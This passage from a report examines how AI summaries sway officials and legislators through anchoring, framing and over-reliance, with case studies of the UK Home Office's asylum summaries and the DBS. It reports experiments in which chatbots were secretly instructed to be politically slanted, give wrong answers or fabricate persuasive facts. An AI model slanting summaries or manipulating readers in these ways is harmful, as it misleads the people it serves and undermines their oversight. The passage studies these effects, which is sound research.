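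The advantage did not last. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, and chance could explain the difference. In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. When they could see the advice, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three of those cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

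In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the machine's wrong assessment, while 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 chose "medium", a compromise between the testimony and the machine's assessment. Anchoring would produce this kind of partial adjustment, although some of the 67 may have been unsure.

Agudo and colleagues also cite a more encouraging experiment, Green and Chen (2019), in which participants predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and then revised it. The evidence therefore supports recording a view first as a partial protection. A committee that did this could also see that its members' median figure had moved from £23m to £34m, and ask what in the draft had persuaded them. Agudo and colleagues would go further and use the machine only for a second opinion, with another person or a committee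 examining any disagreement.

### Reading originals first and comparing rival summaries

The experiments on reading order give some support to reading a sample of submissions before the summary. In the shopping study, a summary influenced attitudes less than half as much, on average, when people had already read some reviews. The reviews could also correct a summary that people had read first, so reading the originals is worthwhile even after the summary.

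The sample can also become an anchor. Four angry letters picked by an official would probably influence a committee at least as much as a summary, so the letters should be chosen at random. Even then, a member who reads 20 of the 2,000 speed-limit responses has about a 5% chance of seeing any of the five firefighter warnings, so each member should read a different sample and then discuss what they found with the others.

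There is less evidence for using rival summaries, and nobody seems to have tested them on officials. If everyone reads them in the same order, the first may still have an advantage. A clerk could vary the order at random between members. Members would still be anchored, but not all on the same summary. In the budget example, some would come to the meeting with about £18m in mind and others with about £34m, and they would have to discuss why. The summaries would need to differ in substance, because models that share an error would all supply the same anchor.

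### Human briefings anchor too

A defender of AI summaries can fairly reply that this is not new, since civil servants have always chosen the options, their order and the first draft. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors in setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. No study described here compares the same text under a human's name and a machine's, so there is no good evidence that a machine's text anchors each reader more strongly.

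An AI-generated summary may differ from other first texts in how many people share it. Suppose five members, each with £23.3m in mind and giving 40% of the weight to what they read, receive briefings from five different sources proposing £10m, £20m, £30m, £40m and £50m. They end up at £18m, £22m, £26m, £30m and £34m, with a median of £26m. If all five read the same £50m summary, they all end up at £34m, and they could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. A ministry's briefing can have the same effect, but members have usually had other briefings from party staff, lobbyists and constituents. If those people all consult the same model, their briefings may only seem varied.

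A model can summarise a large consultation soon after it closes, when many members have yet to think about the subject. Officials take longer to analyse the responses by hand, and in the meantime members read letters, meet people and form opinions.

A summary of 50,000 responses also looks complete, whereas an adviser's note does not. A reader who believes the summary contains everything has little reason to open the submissions, although reading them is the best-supported way to correct it. The low cost of machine-written summaries could also make a remedy affordable, since a public body that can afford one can easily afford three, along with a random selection of original submissions for each member.

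## Framing and persuasion in a text that reads as neutral

A summary can also change readers' judgment through framing, which alters the wording, order or emphasis but not the facts. *NeuS* (2022), a paper on neutral news summaries, distinguishes two forms. Informational framing is a slanted selection of what to include, often an extra detail that changes the overall impression. Lexical framing is slanted word choice, such as "warned" in place of "said".

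Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone thinks or does. When a campaigner argues for a lower speed limit, the minister can see the aim and allow for it. Manipulation is also deliberate, but it bypasses people's judgment, for example by hiding its purpose. An official who opposes the lower limit manipulates the minister by arranging a supposedly neutral briefing to make it look unpopular. If a language model happens to arrange the facts in the same way, nobody has tried to persuade or manipulate the minister. But the minister still reads the same words and probably draws the same conclusion, so looking for bad intent would miss this kind of framing.

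### Two accurate summaries of ten submissions

Suppose ten people write to the minister about the lower speed limit.

| People | View | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support it | All mention children's safety |
| 3 | Support it only if buses keep to their timetables | One also mentions children's safety |
| 3 | Oppose it | All mention delivery costs |

Summary A reads: "Seven in ten respondents support a lower limit, and most of them mention children's safety. Some want the government to protect bus timetables. Three have concerns about delivery costs."

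Summary B reads: "Only four in ten respondents support the lower limit as it stands. The rest oppose it or would accept it only if buses keep to their timetables. Opponents warn that deliveries will cost more."

Every sentence in both summaries is true, but a minister would probably go ahead after reading A and reconsider after reading B. The biggest difference is that A counts the three people who set a condition as supporters, while B groups them with the opponents. B also leaves out children's safety, adds "only", and uses "warn" for the opponents where A uses "concerns".

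Theme-matching tests like Consult's could not distinguish A from B, because both fit the same labels and counts. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a study of framing in 27 summarisation models, reports that standard measures of summary quality largely miss such shifts in perspective. It found heightened framing even in summaries about science and public health, where readers would expect neutral wording.

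Officials could remove the biggest difference by always reporting the three groups separately, as four for, three with a condition and three against. They would still have to choose which group comes first and which reasons to mention.

### How often summarising changes the tone

A model can change the tone of its source without any instruction to do so. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had several models summarise news interviews and Amazon reviews. Another model then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers' measure of framing is a simple share:

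φ = summaries whose label differs from their source's / all summaries

On average, φ was 26.4%. In 10.1% of cases, the summary also gave extra weight to the early part of the source.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports the direction of these changes. GPT-3.5 changed the label of 16% of product reviews. About half of those became more favourable and half less, so the overall balance hardly moved. But positive or negative reviews that became neutral made up roughly 11 of the 16 percentage points. Full reversals between positive and negative never exceeded 4% for any model in that version. If a model condensed consultation responses one by one in this way, the summary might preserve the balance of opinion but make the public sound calmer than it was.

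The measure is crude. In one example, a reviewer liked a tablet's price and apps, complained about its storage and decided to return it. The summary kept the praise, the complaints and the return, but the label changed from neutral for the review to negative for the summary. The summary was arguably fair, since the reviewer did not want the tablet. All the models were also small or old by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence about the models governments might use today.

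Telling a model to be unbiased achieved little. When one Llama model was instructed to cover the whole text and preserve its sentiment, the share of reviews whose tone changed stayed at about 15%, and the share of summaries that leaned towards the beginning of the text rose from 7% to 23%. Most of the other 17 remedies also involved trade-offs.

To test whether such changes affect decisions, the team showed 70 people either original reviews or AI summaries. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading a review, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The researchers had picked examples with extreme changes in framing, so the gap indicates the effect a badly slanted summary can have, not the effect of a typical one.

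Real summaries can also be consistently biased in one direction. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves. The gap was largest for low-rated hotels and for those with few reviews. If summaries of public consultations followed the same pattern, they would overstate support most for unpopular proposals.

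### One-sided summaries of balanced search results

The search experiment by Xu and colleagues isolates the effect of selection better than the shopping test does. Each participant saw 12 search results, in random order, about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results covered benefits, four covered harms and four were neutral. Four in five participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary drew entirely on the listed results, so these participants had no more information than those without one.

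The summaries still shifted people's views. The table gives the average shift in the summary's direction on a six-point scale, compared with people who saw only the results.

| | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Views on policy | 0.06 | 0.34 |

People who saw the same 12 results but opposite summaries therefore ended up 0.77 of a point apart in their attitudes and 0.40 apart on policy. Chance could explain the benefits summary's effects on intentions and policy. It could also explain the differences between the two columns, so the experiment does not show that emphasising harm works better. The effects were modest overall, with the summaries accounting for about 5% of the variation in attitudes and under 2% in views on policy.

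An official summary would rarely be as one-sided as these. Participants could not click through to any source, but the other side of the argument was on the same page. A committee with the submissions in an annex also has the other side available, but its members would have to open the annex to read it.

### A city budget and a slanted chatbot

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor dividing a city's remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants proposed a split, sent it to a chatbot for comment, exchanged at least three messages with it and then made a final decision. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral, and nobody told participants it might be biased.

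The largest changes came when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the participant's. They are in percentage points of the budget.

| | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The Democrats moved 8.4% of the money away from education and welfare, and the Republicans moved the same share towards them. These are changes from people's own first proposals, so some might have happened with any chatbot. Four of the eight changes differed clearly from those people made after talking to the neutral chatbot: education in both groups, veterans' services among Democrats and public safety among Republicans.

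Fisher and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the conversations and checked a sample by hand. They found no clear difference in persuasion techniques between the slanted and neutral chatbots, which all appealed to values and authority. But the framing differed, with the conservative chatbot speaking more about security and "the safety of our citizens" and the liberal one more about fairness and "a more equitable society".

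Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, which a reader can't do with a printed summary. In a second task, people used it more for reference. They had to form a view on little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to end), and four in five first questions asked what the subject was. The conservative chatbot lowered both parties' support for the policies that liberals usually favour.

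The neutral chatbot also made both Democrats and Republicans more supportive of those same policies, although nobody had instructed it to promote them. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people may not have firm party positions on subjects they rarely hear about. A summary of an obscure technical bill could have a similar effect even if its author took care to be neutral.

### Why facts persuade, even when they are wrong

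Much larger experiments have examined what makes AI text persuasive when it is meant to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 UK adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a model that argued for one side. Some instead read a 200-word persuasive message. Conversations moved opinion 41% or 52% further than the message, depending on the model. Those gaps imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points on a 100-point scale. That is the most relevant figure for a written summary, but it is probably too high for one that isn't trying to persuade.

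Supplying many facts was the most effective approach. An instruction to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a larger increase than storytelling or moral appeals produced. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

With that instruction, however, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to be why it was persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

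In 2026 some of the same researchers tested newer models against crowd workers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. The AI normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and debaters who had received extra coaching matched its persuasiveness.

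People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the other side had lied or made things up. Readers of an official summary may do no better, since they expect its facts to be right and often can't check them quickly.

These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A committee that votes a week after reading its briefing would benefit little from this fading.

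### Writing assistants and the failure of warnings

Framing can also enter a text when someone asks AI to help write it. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. A model then produced a version from each person's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the proposal. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

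Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing how the writers had produced them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 23.4 points more informative, 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, but 3.7 points less angry. Because the tone became milder, a reader who judges neutrality by tone could easily miss that the opinions came across as stronger.

The distortion was about half as large when the model rewrote a full paragraph as when it had only a rating to work from. People can use AI to write their consultation submissions, and even a perfectly faithful summary of those submissions would pass on the distortion. Officials might then conclude that the public's views are firmer and less angry than they are.

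Röttger and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the distortion. They showed writers a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers edited no more than before and liked the AI versions just as much. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference either. Training a separate model to pick less distorting versions worked better, but users were less willing to accept those versions.

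An assistant can also change what its user thinks. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant configured to favour one side shifted what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. A later experiment, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, found a similar shift on issues such as the death penalty. According to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them before or after the task did not reduce the shift.

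The same suggestions had less influence as static text. A slanted assistant may therefore influence the civil servant who uses it to draft a recommendation more than the minister who reads the recommendation. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. The suggestions arrive while writers are still working out what to say, and writers then rewrite them in their own tone and support them with their own experience. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but it describes how an official could adopt a model's framing and believe it is their own.

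### Whether readers think machines are neutral

A summary may influence readers partly because they believe machines don't take sides. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra notes that people tended to see the Habermas Machine's statements as more neutral than those of human mediators. Sætra worries that people who see the statements this way may engage less critically with what they propose, but doesn't measure this effect. The machine's wording could also explain why people rated its statements as more neutral.

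The evidence that people overlook bias is stronger. The Transmitter reports experiments in which participants called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", even when the models just echoed the participants' own views. Most participants in the *Science Advances* experiment thought the biased suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". In the search experiment, people trusted the summary equally whether it covered only benefits or only harms. Of the people who talked to Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots, 54% recognised the bias, but they were influenced about as much as those who did not. The groups were small, so the test could have missed a modest difference in influence.

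None of this shows that readers would be more suspicious of the same words from a person. Testing that requires putting different labels on identical text. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a nine-month field experiment of this kind on an Asian car-sales website, where the average vehicle cost about $62,000. Labelling a balanced summary as AI-generated led to more enquiries but fewer purchases than showing the same summary without a label. Buyers may have found the label reassuring while browsing but less so when they had to commit a large sum. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

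In the search experiment, the summaries generally had more influence on people who trusted AI more. Some AI output is visibly partisan, such as a chatbot's criticism of a party's motion in Canada's House of Commons. Summary B doesn't visibly take a side, so its readers have less reason to ask whose case it helps.

### Whether legislators are harder to sway

Applying the percentages above to a parliament would be a mistake, because nearly all these participants were members of the public doing a short online task with nothing at stake for anyone else. Legislators have staff to check a summary, parties to tell them what position to take, and opponents who will attack a slanted account.

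Knowing the subject probably gives readers some protection, but it looks limited. In the search experiment, the benefits summaries had less effect on the attitudes of people who already felt familiar with the topic, but familiarity made no clear difference to the effect of the harms summaries. In the 2026 persuasion study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with less knowledge of the issue and 5.4 among those with more.

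Democrats and Republicans moved towards the other side's budget despite their party loyalty. But they were only playing the role of mayor and had no voters or colleagues to answer to. A real mayor who cut education after promising to protect it would have to explain why.

The earlier experiments on politicians' decision-making errors give little reason to assume that legislators are immune. But those experiments did not test AI summaries, so how legislators respond to a slanted one is unknown.

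Opponents are probably the best protection, but like the critics of Canada's AI consultation, they need the source material and a reason to look at it. If Summary A suits both the government and the opposition, perhaps nobody will ask why it lists three people as supporters when they had set a condition. Staff are a safeguard only if they read the submissions, because an adviser who works from the summary will start from its framing.

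Legislators are therefore likely to be hardest to sway on issues they have campaigned on. But they also vote on many technical amendments outside their field, and may know little more about these than the participants in these experiments did.

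## Over-reliance and the limits of human review

Public bodies often respond to worries about AI summaries by promising that a person will check them. Such a check helps only if that person notices when a summary is wrong.

Over-reliance means following a machine more often than its accuracy warrants. Testing for it requires measuring both the share of correct outputs that people accept and the share of wrong outputs that they reject. Reliance is warranted to the extent that both shares are high. The overall rate at which people follow a machine is not enough to judge this, because someone who accepts everything may have a similar rate to someone who skilfully rejects a few errors.

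Always following a model can be sensible when an official has no way to tell which of its answers are wrong. If the model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an official who always follows it is also right 80% of the time. An official who reverses a random fifth of the answers to show independence is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). This changes if the official has the original submissions, because an hour's reading might expose some of the errors.

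### Automation bias, complacency and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. An official who approves the speed-limit summary without reading any submissions may pass on a false statement or fail to act on something the summary left out, such as the warnings about volunteer firefighters. The omission is harder to notice because there is no suspicious sentence to check.

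Reviewers become complacent over time. An official might check the first summary against fifty submissions, the fifth against ten and the twentieth against none, because the earlier summaries were fine.

Selective adherence means accepting output that fits one's existing view and doubting output that doesn't. A minister who favours the lower limit might accept a summary reporting public support but order a second look at one reporting opposition. The second look may be reasonable, but if the minister orders one only when the summary is unwelcome, errors in the minister's favour will go uncorrected.

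*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), an older Council of Europe report, quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a machine's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do better. It adds that following the computer can be a way to limit one's own responsibility. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduced automation bias. Public scrutiny may reduce this bias in elected members less than their visibility suggests, because voters and journalists see how a member votes but rarely see whether the member checked the briefing.

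### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries for a ministry and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60 of those and approve the other 40, along with the 900 correct summaries. The review reduces the error rate from 10% in the original summaries to 4.3% in the approved ones. But the 40 remaining errors reach decision makers with a human's approval, which gives a minister less reason to question them.

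The ministry then buys a better model that gets only 50 summaries wrong. The benefit depends on whether the reviewers stay alert.

| Wrong summaries per 1,000 | Share caught | Number caught | Wrong but approved | Wrong as a share of all approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 | 4.5% |

If the reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, as many wrong summaries get through as before, and if they catch 10%, more get through. Their approval also becomes less informative. In the third row, approval raises the chance that a summary is correct only from 95% to 96%, so a minister who treats it as a serious check is mistaken.

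These catch rates are invented, but people do tend to miss rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The total number of misses still fell, from about 35 per 1,000 images to 3, because there were far fewer targets. Checking a text against its sources is a different task, but the same arithmetic applies. A better model reduces the number of errors reviewers miss as long as errors fall by a larger factor than the miss rate rises.

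### Experiments with officials and other professionals

The best-known public-sector experiments did not find general automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and was attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it was attributed to the algorithm than when it was attributed to the expert.

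The second study did find selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third study, of civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias.

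They compared trust in a machine with trust in a person, and people can rely too much on both, so their results do not rule out over-reliance on machines. A minister who accepts any confident briefing, whether a person or a machine wrote it, would show no automation bias in such a test.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission studied what happens when overseers know that a system is biased. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. About a third worked alone. The others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told them which kind they had and what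 it meant for discrimination.

Participants followed the advice 55% of the time with either AI, and the warning did not change this rate. Someone choosing at random from each pair would match the recommendation about half the time, so participants were not following it blindly. Even so, the generic AI made their choices more discriminatory. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants sometimes overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred.

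Some participants may have followed the biased advice because they expected to earn more by doing so. Participants were paid more if the applicants they chose did well, and the generic AI was the better predictor, with 91% accuracy in the hiring task compared with 85% for the fair one. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, which appointing a human overseer does not by itself provide.

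### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Newer experiments have tested language models directly. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

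Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give correct answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In the first of three studies, participants with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

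Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working out their own. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the rest. Cognitive surrender persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback. It was stronger among people who trusted AI more and those less inclined to effortful thinking.

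A participant could have caught most of the wrong answers with a line of arithmetic, while a minister who doubts a consultation summary may need days to check it. But the minister has staff and more reason to care than someone solving puzzles for a study, so the 15-point drop is not an estimate for government.

*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. In the researchers' own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

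### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office has used AI to summarise asylum interviews since April 2026. This shows how human review can work when officials have both a long source and a short AI-written version of it, although each summary condenses one person's account rather than a group's views, and caseworkers are deciding individual claims rather than deliberating on policy.

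The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilot, in which decision-makers used AI summaries of interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. Over two eight-week phases in 2024, they logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without summaries logged 95. Specialists read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% they considered inaccurate or incomplete. With the rest, decision-makers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving the department puts at 32%. This implies that the work took about 49 minutes instead of 72.

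The Home Office found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse. It examined over-reliance by interviewing 11 users, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, since people in the shopping experiment often underestimated how much a summary had influenced them. More importantly, the pilot could not test whether decision-makers would catch a bad summary, because specialists had already removed the ones they thought were bad. A proper test would leave some known errors in the summaries and tell the decision-makers about them before they settled a claim.

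Critics often quote the pilot's finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That figure appears to represent six people, since only 26 answered the first-phase survey and the Home Office excluded the six replies from the second phase. The department called the pilots small-scale and recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

The tool went live on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, had told Parliament that the tool's error rate was 9%, the figure from the pilot. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the tool runs on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, spent six months obtaining information through freedom of information requests and questions from two members of Parliament.

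### The check in which 45 of 203 summaries failed

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the failure rate for all live summaries was probably between 17% and 28%.

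Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group's calculation that 22% of the sample failed at the first stage and 15% at the second. These percentages can't be added because the second review covered summaries already counted in the first. The 15% is the more cautious estimate, as it counts only summaries that failed the second review.

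Open Rights Group describes both figures as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, but the tests were different. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. According to a Home Office reply quoted by Illingworth, a live summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a poor score on that does not make it fail. A live summary can therefore fail for being unhelpful even if it is accurate, or pass despite omitting something crucial. The results show that many live summaries were inadequate by the department's own standard, but not that the error rate has doubled since the pilot.

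The group also says that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, but this is an estimate because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The estimate is based on four months at about 17,500 cases a month, but the tool went live at the end of April, so 0.4% may be closer. A random sample of 203 can give a useful estimate of the failure rate, but it is far too small to protect claimants, because almost every flawed summary would reach a decision-maker without a specialist having seen it.

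Decision-makers are responsible for catching those summaries. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Norris explained that the tool is only an aid and cannot decide a claim. Decision-makers must read all the evidence specific to the claimant, and regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that decision-makers do not have to verify the summary against the original. Both statements can be true. Decision-makers will probably notice a serious mistake if they read the transcript carefully, but they may miss it if they only skim the transcript to confirm the summary.

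The time saving makes it harder to assume that decision-makers read the transcripts carefully. Illingworth notes that the 23 minutes saved came from reviewing transcripts, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because users told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory of a case, so some of the saving may have come from less rereading. The pilot didn't measure these effects separately, and its times came from the decision-makers' own logs.

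Other features make errors harder to find. The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Illingworth reports that the department's mandatory monthly quality check does not cover the summary, and that staff sent only seven reports to the problem inbox in four months. This could mean that there were few problems or that few staff reported them.

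Claimants are best placed to notice that a summary has left out an important part of their account. They can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary. Norris confirmed that the department does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and said the introduction of AI had not changed this. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that three barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that aspects of this use of AI are likely to be unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know about it.

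The promised efficiency is also uncertain. According to EIN, the group found that average monthly decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures show that saving 23 minutes on one task need not lead to faster decisions overall, but they are not evidence that the tool slowed decisions, because staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain the changes.

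### Summaries with citations at the UK barring service

Another UK body, the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), has recognised over-reliance as a risk and given its AI summaries citations. The DBS keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, describes the summary tool's official record, published in October 2026. When a caseworker first opens a referral submitted through the online portal, an AI summary is already attached, and each point cites a source document. About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 referrals a month, or roughly 75 each.

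Before the launch, the DBS tested the tool on made-up data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. It has not published an accuracy figure. The DBS warns in its record that caseworkers may place "undue reliance" on the summaries, and says it addresses this risk through training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that these are all instructions to rely on the tool less. That objection applies less to the quality checks, which could catch errors that an individual caseworker misses, but the DBS has not reported whether any of the measures work.

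The citations are an improvement on the asylum pilot because a caseworker can look up any claim in seconds. They don't help the caseworker notice a missing claim. The software also checks automatically that its statements follow from the passages it retrieved, but a summary could pass every check even if the software never retrieved a crucial page.

Omissions are especially dangerous at this stage. When the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) intends to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can challenge a false statement. But if a summary leaves out evidence of harm and the caseworker closes the referral, the DBS does not invite anyone to object.

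### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names and describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* says the Act also requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

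The wording of Article 14 fits the problem well, but its awareness requirement is easy to meet. Participants in the Commission's experiment knew their AI was biased but followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a system could meet the awareness requirement even if its reviewers missed most errors.

The Act does not bind the Home Office or the DBS, because the UK is outside the EU. An EU country's asylum tool could be covered, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, which can include those that only prepare material for a human assessment. A supplier could claim this exemption by using the Home Office's argument that the summary is merely an aid and does not influence the outcome.

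The EU rule written to address automation bias applies only to listed uses of AI, and the list does not include summaries of public consultations or briefings for legislators. The nearest entries cover AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law, and AI intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. Neither covers a minister reading a consultation summary about a speed limit or a legislator reading a briefing before voting on an amendment. The rule therefore leaves out most of the consensus outputs that governments use.

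### The cost of rejecting good output

Rejecting good advice from an algorithm also makes decisions worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to follow an algorithm too little. In the Commission's experiment, people who overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences undid some of its benefit.

Shaw and Nave's results can also support using a chatbot. If a chatbot raises scores by 25 points when it is right and lowers them by 15 when it is wrong, then at an accuracy of p the average change is 25p − 15(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 37.5%. If these effects stayed the same regardless of accuracy, even people who uncritically relied on a fairly poor chatbot would do better on average than people without one.

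Stricter review can therefore leave more summaries wrong. In the ministry's original 1,000 summaries, reviewers caught 60 of the 100 errors. Suppose staff rewrite every rejected summary by hand and, like the model, get 10% wrong. Six of the 60 rewritten summaries are then wrong, which makes 46 with the 40 errors that reviewers missed. Now suppose the ministry tells its reviewers to be stricter, and they catch 80 errors but also reject 270 correct summaries. Staff rewrite 350 summaries and get 35 wrong. With the 20 errors still missed, the total rises to 55, and staff have nearly six times as much rewriting to do.

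The benefit of rejecting an AI summary depends on how good the human alternative is. Without AI, people would have to summarise a large consultation themselves, and reviewers in the tests of Consult often disagreed with one another about the same answer. Rejecting the AI summary of a consultation may therefore just replace one set of errors with another. An asylum decision-maker who distrusts a summary can go back to the transcript, which the Home Office already requires them to read. This takes time and makes claimants wait longer, but it doesn't introduce a second summary with its own errors.

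## When the output replaces research or consultation

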